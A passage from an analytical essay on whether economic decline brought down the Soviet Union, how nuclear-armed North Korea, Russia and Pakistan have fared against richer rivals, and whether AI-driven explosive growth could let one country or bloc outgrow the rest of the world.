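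In Beissinger's account of Ukraine, the West's lead also contributed indirectly to the break-up if economic pressure helped to cause the retreat and the retreat encouraged Ukrainians to leave. That is a much weaker claim than that the United States outcompeted the Soviet Union until it broke apart.

### How a stable command economy can fail suddenly

Soviet output was still growing slowly in 1989, but real incomes then fell by a third in four years. Harrison used a game between two players to explain how an economy could look stable for decades and then fail so fast.

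One player, the dictator, decides whether to monitor production. The other, the producer, who stands for workers and managers alike, then decides whether to work hard or shirk. If the dictator is monitoring, he can reward hard work and punish shirking. If he isn't, the producer can also steal. The outcome depends on these quantities:

- *f*, the extra output from hard work, and *e*, what the effort costs the producer
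- *m*, the dictator's cost of monitoring, and *s*, what the producer steals when nobody is watching
- *r*, the reward for hard work, and *p*, what a punishment costs the producer
- *q*, the output the dictator loses by punishing, since a skilled worker in a labour camp or a worse job produces less

Total collapse threatens when monitoring costs more than the theft it prevents (*m* > *s*), because the dictator then gains from it only if it also makes people work. While producers believe he will punish them, the system holds together if he can find a reward that satisfies

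e − p ≤ r ≤ δ_D (f + s − m)

People prefer to shirk if the value is below the left-hand side, and the dictator prefers to break his promises and stop monitoring if it is above the right-hand side. The factor δ_D, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to next period's income relative to this period's.

Producers who no longer expect punishment can strike, and the condition becomes

e + δ_P s ≤ r ≤ f + s − m − q(1/δ_D − 1)

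where δ_P is the producers' own weight on the future. They now want full compensation for their effort, plus something for the theft they are giving up. The dictator has to subtract the cost of punishing enough people to restore order.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let *e* = 10, *p* = 6, *f* = 20, *s* = 8, *m* = 12, *q* = 15, δ_D = 0.9 and δ_P = 0.8. While people fear punishment, any reward from 4 to 14.4 keeps the economy going. Once they stop fearing it, they want at least 16.4, but the dictator will pay no more than about 14.3. No bargain is then possible, even though the factories, the workers' skills and the costs have not changed.

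In Harrison's history, earlier Soviet leaders guarded their reputation for harshness because it let them run a system they lacked the means to defend. Andropov tightened workplace discipline in 1983, and effort improved for a few years. Gorbachev relaxed the plan in 1987 and expected people to work harder, but they worked less. In the summer of 1989 miners went on strike on an unprecedented scale, and the government gave them concessions instead of punishing them. Harrison thinks producers everywhere concluded that they would not be punished either, and output began to collapse the next year.

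The timing is the best evidence for the model, but too much happened between 1989 and 1990 for timing alone to confirm it. The miners struck a few months after the first contested elections, and the republics were already ignoring Moscow when production fell. Harrison rejects one rival explanation, the breakdown of trade between republics and with Eastern Europe. This breakdown should have hurt small, trade-dependent republics more than Russia, and he finds very weak evidence that it did.

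He also calls the outcome a forced surrender, meaning that punishing workers had become too great a burden for Gorbachev. If Kotkin is right about the leaders' restraint, Gorbachev might have refused to punish them even if it had been easy. The model works either way, because it requires only that workers stop expecting punishment, but if Gorbachev would have refused anyway, responsibility for the outcome shifts from long-term trends to one man's scruples.

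Some of those long-term trends came from abroad. Harrison argues that educated workers wanted more for their effort partly because they knew how far their incomes lagged behind Western ones. Harsh punishment also did more damage to Moscow's reputation and trade as other countries signed human rights conventions. Monitoring workers came to require more resources for domestic reasons. Harrison's rough measure of this is the share of adults in the Communist Party, whose members had to check on their workplaces. That share grew from 5 per cent in the 1950s to 9 per cent in the late 1980s. Harrison is unimpressed by the evidence that the defence burden damaged growth.

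### Institutions built for catching up

Monitoring also gets harder when nobody knows what a factory should be able to produce. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, bases his explanation of the Soviet slowdown on this problem. A government that is catching up can copy a foreign steelworks and know roughly how much steel the copy should produce. At the technological frontier, there is no existing plant to compare against. Someone has to try many designs, most of which will fail, and a planner cannot easily tell whether a design failed for lack of effort.

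Frey's main example is Zelenograd, a town on the edge of Moscow that Khrushchev meant to be a Soviet Silicon Valley. Engineers in California moved between start-ups that were testing different ideas at the same time, while government officials in Moscow directed all the work at Zelenograd. He thinks the Soviet Union had enough talented scientists but gave them no room to explore.

Harrison's work supports him on two points. In *Information and Command* (2002), Harrison argues that Soviet producers often failed to generate useful economic information, or hid it, and that much of the information they did provide was poor. He also suggests that Soviet industry stayed with mass production partly because more flexible methods would have been harder to monitor. If so, the command system could not have modernised its factories without giving up some control over them.

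Frey's argument works better for computers than for the economy as a whole. Most Soviet civilian industry was still far behind the technological frontier in 1980 and had plenty left to copy, so by his theory planning should have kept producing fast growth there. His other cases also show that countries can survive slower growth. Japan fell behind in software after 1990, and Italy, Spain and Portugal went through what he calls "two lost decades", but none of them broke up. Unsuitable institutions can explain why the Soviet Union stopped catching up, but they aren't enough to explain its collapse.

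His account is also partly about foreign competition. Soviet institutions had hardly changed since the years of fast growth, but they became inadequate because companies elsewhere had moved on to something planners could not manage. Without a more advanced rival, the same institutions would have done less harm.

### Whether ideas or money moved Gorbachev

In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), Robert English made the strongest challenge to the economic explanation of the retreat. He criticised Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material causes over the influence of Gorbachev and the other "new thinkers". Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same issue of *International Security*.

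The two sides agree on much. English accepts that the Soviet Union was the most overextended empire in modern history, that reform could not have begun without economic decline, and that Gorbachev was most successful at winning over conservatives when he cited economic necessity. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) accept that the reformers acted on ideals, that conservatives obstructed particular arms agreements, and that Gorbachev's political skill helped him.

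English disagrees with Brooks and Wohlforth about how likely any other policy was. He argues that decline was not enough to produce the retreat and that Gorbachev had intended radical change from the start. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that they never called decline sufficient and claimed only that it made cutting commitments the most probable response. They complain, fairly, that English does not say how probable the alternatives were, but they give no figure of their own.

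Much of the argument depends on an interview with General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy to Marshal Ogarkov. English quotes Gareev describing a different policy, in which the Soviet Union would abandon its clients in the Third World, stay out of the war in Afghanistan and stop matching American weapons one for one. Brooks and Wohlforth reread the interview and found that he had also wanted smaller armed forces with three branches instead of five, a reduced presence in Eastern Europe and no more aircraft carriers. They call this a hard-liner's version of retrenchment and point out that it went further than anything Gorbachev did before the end of 1988.

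They are right that Gareev did not defend the old policy, but his plan would have reduced the garrisons in Eastern Europe without giving up the region.

The evidence about Marshal Yazov is similar. English thinks he supported Gorbachev to protect his career, and cites a biography by a fellow officer. Brooks and Wohlforth take a different story from the same book. After becoming minister, Yazov ordered a study of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century. Like Gareev, he was thinking about economies, and the reform that impressed him most was the large troop cut that the war minister Dmitry Miliutin made after Russia lost the Crimean War, as part of a plan to modernise the country.

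Brooks and Wohlforth concede that Soviet leaders, Gorbachev included, would have been happy to keep Eastern Europe if its citizens had not organised to overthrow their governments. In their view, what had changed was how much Moscow would sacrifice to stop them. They call Soviet policy before 1989 "retrenchment" rather than "retreat".

This narrows the disagreement, and it limits how far the economic explanation supports premise 2. The loss of Eastern Europe required a government short of money, millions of East Europeans willing to challenge it, and a leader who would not use force against them. Gorbachev would have kept the troops in their barracks whether he thought force was too expensive or thought it was wrong, so the events of 1989 cannot show which was his reason.

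### A Soviet Union that did not reform

Kotkin believes the elite could have kept the old system going for decades if it had wanted to, according to a review in *Inquiries Journal*. Harrison quotes several other specialists. Vladimir Kontorovich thought the system might still exist if Andropov had lived longer or if Gorbachev had been less sure of himself. Alexander Dallin expected that without Gorbachev it would have "hobbled along". Archie Brown denied only that the timing and manner of the end were inevitable. Harrison himself thinks rising costs would eventually have defeated the command system, but he gives no date.

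There are good reasons to think the Soviet Union would otherwise have lasted a fairly long time. Dissidents were few, and in surveys most people supported state ownership of heavy industry and guaranteed jobs. Andropov's campaign had shown that enforcing discipline still worked. If the United States had gone on growing one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet Union, Soviet output would have fallen from about 52 per cent of the American level in 1985 to about 41 per cent in 2010. That would have been humiliating but hardly fatal, since much poorer nuclear-armed regimes have survived. The worst years would probably have been the 1990s, when oil was cheap, and a Soviet government that got through them would have benefited from high oil prices in the following decade.

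However, the country could not have avoided a new generation of leaders. Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko had all died in office within 28 months. Eastern Europe was also becoming more expensive for Moscow, and a crisis there could have forced any general secretary to make a decision. The Soviet Union might have lasted another ten or twenty years, though that is only a reasonable guess.

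Zubok thinks better reform, rather than no reform, might have saved the Soviet Union. Beissinger lists the plans Zubok has in mind, from Andropov's modest changes to two market programmes of 1990, and finds little evidence that any of them could have done so. By 1990 no economic plan could work until someone had settled whether Moscow or the republics were in charge. China's success is a poor guide, since 80 per cent of its people lived in the countryside when its reforms began, it had a tradition of family farming, and foreign investors came for its cheap labour.

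Force might have held more of the Union together. Soviet troops killed over a hundred people in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, in January 1990, and Beissinger thinks that without this crackdown Azerbaijan would have joined the six republics that were openly leaving by the end of the year. But he also thinks most Soviet officials were unwilling to use violence on the scale needed to hold the whole country together, and that by early 1991 it was too late.

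If Soviet leaders wanted reform because the West was ahead, then the West's lead was a distant cause of everything that followed. The timing suggests that it was. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, notes that Wohlforth dates the arrival of new ideas among the top leaders to 1982–83, when relative decline had become undeniable. Brooks and Wohlforth add that many reformers recalled that Western living standards or military technology had influenced their thinking. English's own history of the new thinkers describes them stressing Soviet weakness and urging the country to learn from the West.

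Kotkin's ideological explanation still depends on the comparison with capitalism. Soviet communism had always promised to do better than capitalism, and in 1961 the party's official programme promised to overtake American output per head within ten years. People who believed that promise had to notice when it wasn't kept. A government that had promised its people only order and independence could have tolerated being behind more easily.

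Although the comparison with the West gave Soviet leaders a reason to change something, it did not give them a reason to hold contested elections, dismantle the party's control of industry or let strikes go unpunished. In 1983, Andropov had responded to the same gap with the West by sending police into shops and bathhouses to look for people who should have been at work.

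## Other nuclear-armed states whose rivals outgrew them

If a rival's growth could bring down any nuclear-armed state, as premise 3 implies, there should be examples besides the Soviet Union. North Korea, Russia since 1991 and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons and rivals with much larger economies. Even the smallest of these gaps, at more than four to one, is wider than the Soviet one was. American output in 1985 was about twice Soviet output, or two and a half times if the CIA overestimated the Soviet economy as badly as some critics think.

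### North Korea

South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's national income in 2025 was 48.5 trillion won, or 1.8 per cent of the South's, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). That makes the South Korean economy 56 times as large, and the American economy about 900 times as large at market exchange rates. North Korea publishes no national accounts, so the bank relies on outside evidence and South Korean prices. The United Nations' dollar estimate is about half the bank's. Even if the North's economy were twice the bank's estimate, the South's would still be 28 times as large.

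James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, uses North Korea as his main example in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can outbid richer opponents. Fearon concludes that North Korea is quite secure against invasion without needing a powerful ally, and that American superiority has not noticeably helped Washington make Kim stop his weapons programme.

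North Korea's nuclear arsenal plausibly helps protect it from invasion, but the timing makes it hard to give the arsenal all the credit. The North first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody had invaded it since the 1953 armistice, although the South had long since become far richer. One likely reason, which Fearon mentions, is that Seoul is close enough for the North to bombard with conventional weapons. When the Clinton administration considered bombing the North's main nuclear site in 1994, the expected casualties in South Korea were a strong argument against it. China has also had a defence treaty with the North since 1961. The arsenal therefore reinforced a deterrent that already worked. It would matter more if China abandoned the North or the United States found a way to disable the North's artillery near Seoul.

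Nuclear weapons have not protected North Korea's economy. A Bank of Korea official told The Korea Times that output has now passed its level in 2017, when the United Nations imposed heavy sanctions. NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* puts 2025 exports at $470 million, led by feathers, wigs, toys and sporting goods. South Korea exported about 1,900 times as much as the North in 2024, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. The recent recovery owes a lot to Russia, which has bought North Korean weapons and received around 15,000 North Korean combat troops for the war in Ukraine.

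The regime has also given up one of its founding aims, uniting Korea under its own rule. Kim's grandfather invaded the South in 1950 to achieve this, and unification remained an official goal until Kim dropped it at the end of 2023. He blamed Seoul's hostility, but he would have had less reason to drop the goal if his government could still hope to absorb the South.

The North Korean regime's survival is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it looks, because the regime had come through its 1990s famine about eight years before its first nuclear test. The famine killed hundreds of thousands of people and was a far worse failure than anything the Soviet government faced in the 1980s. Harrison's model of the command economy better explains the regime's survival, since North Koreans never had reason to think the government had stopped punishing people.

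### Russia after 1991

The World Bank's *Russian Federation* page puts Russian output at $2.17 trillion in 2024, so the American economy was 13.5 times as large at market exchange rates. The ratio fell to 12 in 2025, mainly because the rouble rose. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower Russian prices, the 2025 ratio was only 4.3, based on the figures in StatisticsTimes' *Projected GDP Ranking*. The United States accounts for 52 per cent of NATO's output, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*, so the alliance's economy is about 23 times Russia's at market rates.

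Russia was much weaker in the 1990s. Its output at purchasing power parity fell by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1997, according to FRED's *Output-side Real GDP at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Russian Federation*. At market exchange rates, World Bank data republished by GeoRank put its output at a low of $196 billion in 1999, when American output was nearly 50 times as large. The rouble's collapse in 1998 exaggerates that gap, because Russian output in dollars halved between 1997 and 1999 while real output hardly changed.

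In the same year Russia suffered two defeats that its arsenal could not prevent. On 12 March 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former Soviet allies, joined NATO. Twelve days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its campaign against the Albanians of Kosovo. Russia strongly objected and would have vetoed the war in the UN Security Council, so NATO bombed for 78 days without the council's approval. Russia still had thousands of strategic warheads, but nobody would have believed a threat to use them to defend Yugoslavia.

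At the end of the war, the fear of escalation protected Russian soldiers in Kosovo but gave Russia little influence over the settlement. In June about 200 of them drove from Bosnia to Kosovo and occupied Pristina airport before NATO troops arrived. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways. The British general on the ground, Michael Jackson, refused, saying he would not start a third world war. But Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria closed their airspace to Russian reinforcements, and Russia never got the separate zone it wanted in Kosovo.

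Sixteen countries joined NATO between 1999 and 2024, and they make up half of its present membership. Seven joined in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union. These countries had asked to join, and a Russian threat to destroy them for signing a treaty would have been hard to believe. Russia used its army where it cared more. It fought Georgia in August 2008, four months after NATO promised that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members. It seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Neither Georgia nor Ukraine has joined NATO, so a much poorer nuclear state can still prevent some losses if it is willing to fight.

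Russia's nuclear arsenal limited Western involvement in the war in Ukraine but did not prevent it. NATO refused to enforce a no-fly zone, and President Biden said that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. The United States did not let Ukraine fire its longest-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024. However, Western governments supplied tanks, missiles and fighter aircraft, often after first refusing, and froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. This fits what Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours about an upper limit on coercion, though the limit was higher than Russian officials' threats suggested and rose during the war.

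Ukraine was less cautious than its allies, although it has no nuclear weapons. Its troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held some of it into the following spring. In June 2025 it attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled deep into the country. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal may deter almost any attempt at conquest, but it does not reliably prevent smaller incursions or attacks on the nuclear forces themselves.

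Sanctions hurt Russia without forcing it to withdraw from Ukraine. According to Voronoi, its economy grew by 3.6 per cent in 2023 and 3.8 per cent in 2024, helped by military spending and by selling more oil and gas to India and China. Growth has since slowed to about 1 per cent a year. The longer-term harm to Russia may come from its neighbours' rearmament. Russia's annexation of Crimea led NATO members to pledge in 2014 to spend 2 per cent of output on defence, but CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* reports that only seven of 29 did so in 2022. In 2025 the alliance spent more than $1.4 trillion on defence, over half of Russia's output at market rates. The comparison overstates NATO's advantage, because soldiers and shells cost less in Russia.

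Russia is also the closest thing to a controlled test of why the Soviet Union broke up. It kept most of the Soviet arsenal and faced the same rival with a wider economic gap, and its economy shrank far more in the 1990s than the Soviet economy had before 1990. If falling behind the United States were enough to break up a nuclear-armed state, Russia should have broken up too. Chechnya did win independence in practice in 1996, but Moscow retook it in a second war that began in 1999 and killed tens of thousands of people. The Russian government was willing to use force on a scale Gorbachev had avoided. Russia was also easier to hold together because about four-fifths of its people were ethnic Russians, compared with half in the Soviet Union. Both differences support the view that the Soviet breakup had mainly domestic causes.

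### Pakistan and India

*Comparing India and Pakistan by Economy* (StatisticsTimes, 2025), using International Monetary Fund data, puts India's 2025 output at 10.5 times Pakistan's at market exchange rates and 10.6 times at purchasing power parity. Later World Bank figures lower the market-rate ratio to 9.7. In 2000 it was 4.7. India has nearly six times as many people, which explains much of the gap but not why it has widened. Pakistanis were richer on average than Indians in 2000 and are now much poorer.

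Pakistan fought India both before and after it acquired nuclear weapons. In December 1971, when neither country had them, India invaded East Pakistan and won in 13 days. East Pakistan became Bangladesh, and Pakistan lost more than half its population. Since Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, India has not attempted a similar invasion. In 1999, India drove Pakistani troops from mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, without crossing the line. But nuclear weapons may not explain the whole difference, because in 1971 India could exploit a civil war in East Pakistan, and an earlier war in 1965 had ended in a draw even though neither side had nuclear weapons.

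India has since become more willing to use force against Pakistan. In 2016 its commandos raided across the Line of Control in Kashmir. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a target near Balakot, the first Indian air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971.

The fighting of May 2025 went further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites it said terrorists used, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Both sides then attacked with drones and missiles, and on 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters. Pakistan's army announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said no meeting was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire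 the same day.

Fear of nuclear war probably helped end the fighting within four days, since neither government sent ground forces across the border and both accepted a ceasefire. The United States also pressed them to stop, and Pakistan was doing fairly well without using nuclear weapons. Each side claims to have shot down several of the other's aircraft, and India's chief of defence staff later admitted some losses. Pakistan flew modern Chinese fighters, so China's help made up for part of India's advantage in wealth.

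India's strikes on Pakistan have become more ambitious as India's economy has pulled ahead. The two trends are plausibly connected, because a richer country can buy more accurate missiles and drones, which let it punish its neighbour without an invasion that might provoke a nuclear response. But Indian politics has also changed, and four clashes are too few to separate the two explanations.

Pakistan has lost ground in other ways. It has sought to change the status of Kashmir since 1947, but when India revoked the autonomy of its part of the territory in 2019, Pakistan could do little beyond cutting trade and downgrading diplomatic relations. The day after the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the treaty for sharing the waters of the Indus, which most Pakistani farming depends on. Pakistan has also needed repeated IMF loans, and FocusEconomics writes that its foreign debt has limited what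 the government can spend on development. Much of this financial trouble comes from poor economic management at home, which has little to do with India.

### Four nuclear states compared

The table adds the Soviet Union to the three newer cases.

| State, with its rival's output as a multiple of its own | Invasion | Coercion | Lost influence | Regime survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1985–1991 (United States: about 2) | None | Limited, though it needed Western aid by the end | Eastern Europe and the Warsaw Pact | No, the state dissolved |
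| North Korea (South Korea: 56) | None since 1953 | Sanctions hurt the economy but did not stop the weapons programme | The aim of ruling all Korea | Yes |
| Russia since 1991 (United States: 12 at market rates, 4.3 at purchasing power) | No attempt at conquest, but Ukraine held part of Kursk | Sanctions did not end its war | Sixteen countries joined NATO, and it could not protect Serbia | Yes |
| Pakistan (India: about 10 on either measure) | No ground invasion since 1998 | Air strikes, and suspension of the water treaty | Little say over Indian-held Kashmir | The state survived, though several governments fell |

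No rival has conquered any of these four states, but all have lost influence or had to give up important aims, and one has dissolved. The cases therefore support Premise 3 as a claim about a state's position abroad, but give it little support as a general claim about survival. The size of the economic gap doesn't predict the outcome. The Soviet Union had the smallest gap and dissolved, while North Korea has by far the largest and the same family still rules it.

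Outside help may be a relevant difference. North Korea, Russia and Pakistan have all been able to trade with China, and Pakistan also buys Chinese weapons, while the Soviet Union had no comparable partner.

Four cases are weak evidence, even when they agree. The three newer ones provide 80 full calendar years to the end of 2025, with 34 for Russia, 27 for Pakistan and 19 for North Korea. If the chance of conquest in any year were *p*, the probability of seeing none in 80 independent years would be (1 − *p*)^80, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 3.7 per cent. But a yearly risk of 3.7 per cent would mean about a 61 per cent chance of conquest over 25 years, which no government would call safe. The true risk is probably far lower, but that judgement rests more on deterrence theory than on the count. The years are also not really independent, since the same leaders and rivals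 appear in most of them.

Conquest has also been rare since 1945 among states without nuclear weapons, so the survival of these nuclear-armed states is weaker evidence that their weapons protected them than it would be if conquest were as common as it was in 1900. Iraq and Libya are usually cited as evidence that nuclear weapons do protect states. Both had given up their nuclear programmes before foreign military action helped to overthrow their governments, in 2003 and 2011 respectively. But Cuba's communist government, 90 miles from Florida, outlived the Soviet Union without nuclear weapons of its own.

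States that acquire nuclear weapons may also differ from others before they have any. In 1965 Pakistan's foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that his people would eat grass if they had to in order to get a bomb. A government prepared to impose such hardship is probably also prepared to suppress a revolt, and might have survived without nuclear weapons. This would make the weapons look more protective than they are. But governments also tend to seek the bomb when they expect an attack, so they start out in more danger than most, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

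Russia did not have to make that choice. It inherited its weapons, and it is what remained of the Soviet Union after the republics that wanted to leave had gone, so its survival is less surprising than North Korea's.

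## How AI-driven growth could let one country outgrow the rest

India's lead over Pakistan took 25 years to double, and the Soviet Union fell only a little further behind the United States in the decade before Gorbachev took office. Premise 4 assumes that AI could open gaps of that size, or much larger ones, within a few years. Tom Davidson describes how this might happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society.)

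Davidson asks whether faster economic growth alone could give the country that leads in AI a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He calls his answer speculative and leaves out military questions, such as whether a nuclear deterrent would still protect the countries left behind.

### Why growth might speed up

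In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. They could spend part of each year's output on more machines but not on more workers, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most work a human can) would remove that limit if robots could also do the physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output to spend. Davidson expects this to cause superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

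Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how strong this feedback must be for growth to speed up. They write output as Y = A·K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which would now include AI workers. Research raises A, but good ideas get harder to find. On an estimate from American data, doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by only 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Growth speeds up if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β must exceed 0.68. If twice as many factories and workers make twice as much, β is 1. Doubling both capital and research effort then eventually multiplies output by about 2.5, so each round of investment can fund a proportionally bigger one.

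They also show that growth could pass 30 per cent a year without any new technology if AI workers are cheap enough. Each AI worker would have to cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output a country saves. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000, roughly the cost of the computing hardware if running an AI worker takes as much computation as their central estimate for a human brain. If it takes ten times as much, they think growth this fast is unlikely at the hardware prices of the time.

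The estimate leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of around $100,000 for an industrial robot, and if every AI worker needed one, by their formula a country would have to save more than 80 per cent of its output. Many AI workers would not need a robot, and robots would get cheaper, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the physical part of the economy. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

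### How a lead widens

Davidson illustrates the effect on two countries with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and t is the number of years since the start. A country's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and k is 0.03 a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
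|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6% | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 15% | 1.4 | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 20 | 60% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 16 | 50 | 150% | 1.9 | 5.8% | 26 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output eight months after the last row, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth.

Both economies in the table follow the same path, and the smaller one is always 16.7 years behind. As growth gets faster, a lag of fixed length produces a larger gap in output. In Davidson's example, one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If output in both countries later doubles every two years, the same 14 years equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

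A lead can also widen quickly without superexponential growth if one country grows fast and the other does not. If one economy grew at a steady 30 per cent a year and its rival grew at 3 per cent, the ratio between them would change by a factor of 1.45 in about 1.6 years. The same change took 25 years in the earlier example based on Soviet growth. A tenfold change would take about ten years.

The equation's weakness is that it makes growth depend only on total size. India's economy was more than ten times as large as Switzerland's in 1900, yet Switzerland's grew faster over the next fifty years. Davidson intends the equation for a world in which AI supplies the labour, where size would probably matter more. Even then, a country would have to invest in the right things and put new techniques to use, which the Soviet Union failed to do despite investing heavily.

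### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

The table treats each country as if it did not trade. Countries that trade share their inputs and their growth, so the equation applies better to trading blocs than to single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

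He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70 per cent of the world total. The same multiple would give China two thirds. Britain's rise is a weak precedent, because it took four centuries and still left Britain with only 8 per cent. Multiplying a very small share by eight is much easier than nearly tripling a share that is already a quarter of the world total.

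Davidson's other route to a majority is an alliance. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent of world output, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. A majority that thin would also take decades to produce a large lead. With the same equation and k at 0.03, a bloc that starts 2 per cent larger than the rest of the world is 24 per cent larger after 30 years. It becomes twice as large just after year 32, when its own economy is about 50 times its original size and growing by roughly 150 per cent a year. An alliance would therefore need a real lead in AI as well as a bare majority.

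No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to work out for itself what ASML already knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Because all countries would shrink by the same proportion, a leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half. Fast growth would also soon make up the loss. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 37 years to triple, but one that doubles every year takes only 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that left it growing faster than the rest.

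But the losses might not be equal. If the leader has 60 per cent of world output and shrinks to a third of its former size, while the other countries keep trading with each other and shrink only to two thirds, the leader's share drops to 43 per cent, less than the others combined. Davidson is probably right that a government might accept a short recession in return for lasting dominance, but it would have to be confident that its rivals would suffer about as much.

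### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's techniques to others through trade, copying, leaks or theft. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt methods others had already developed.

Something similar has happened in AI. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published a graph showing how its results improved with more computing time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Davidson thinks the announcement and the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Foreign companies can also train their own models on answers from a leader's model, and anyone who buys a robot or a chip can take it apart.

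To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. An American company that sells advanced AI to a German manufacturer keeps the profit, while the country as a whole loses some of its lead. Companies would be strongly tempted to sell because AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects that, by default, AI would help German workers build new robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there.

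History suggests that the technology would spread to other countries. Erdil and Besiroglu note that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s people smuggled out machines and blueprints and emigrated illegally, and in the 1840s the government gave up the policy. But Britain stayed ahead for those sixty years. If a country's economy doubled every few years, a ban that leaked as slowly as England's could be enough for it to outgrow the rest.

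The main uncertainty is how fast other countries could copy the leader's technology. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster while foreign engineers still worked at human speed, they would spend months taking apart products that were already obsolete. Spying would also be harder, because fewer people would know the important secrets. But foreign engineers would presumably have AI too, either their own or a version the leader sold them. Copying is normally easier than inventing, so AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying. The leader's technology would fail to spread only if followers had to copy it with much worse AI than the leader's.

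The faster economies grow, the further a given lag in time puts the follower behind in output. Suppose two countries are alike except that one is four months behind, which was roughly DeepSeek's lag. The leader's economy is 1 per cent larger if output grows 3 per cent a year, 26 per cent larger if it doubles every year, and 16 times as large if it doubles every month. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, factories and machines would double in about a year. At that rate, a follower that stayed a few months behind would at first remain a serious competitor. He thinks that with the best possible technology, the doubling time might fall to weeks.

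DeepSeek is only one case, from a time when AI did little of the research itself. A country's lag in developing AI models may also be much shorter than its lag in using them, because a country with a good model but few chips could not run many copies of it. Export controls on chips would then hold it back more than secrecy about ideas would.

Davidson doubts that a single company could outgrow the world, for the same arithmetical reason. He imagines a company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by the end of the nine months, but if it doubled once a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. In a later correction, he said the company's chances were somewhat better than he had thought, because a burst of AI progress before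 the nine months began might make monthly doubling easier. He still considers it unlikely that the company would succeed.

Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The United States might struggle to coordinate this because American companies compete with each other and many Americans would object to shutting out friendly democracies. He can imagine a small group making the effort after seizing power with the help of obedient AI, but he thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

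### Splits within the winning bloc

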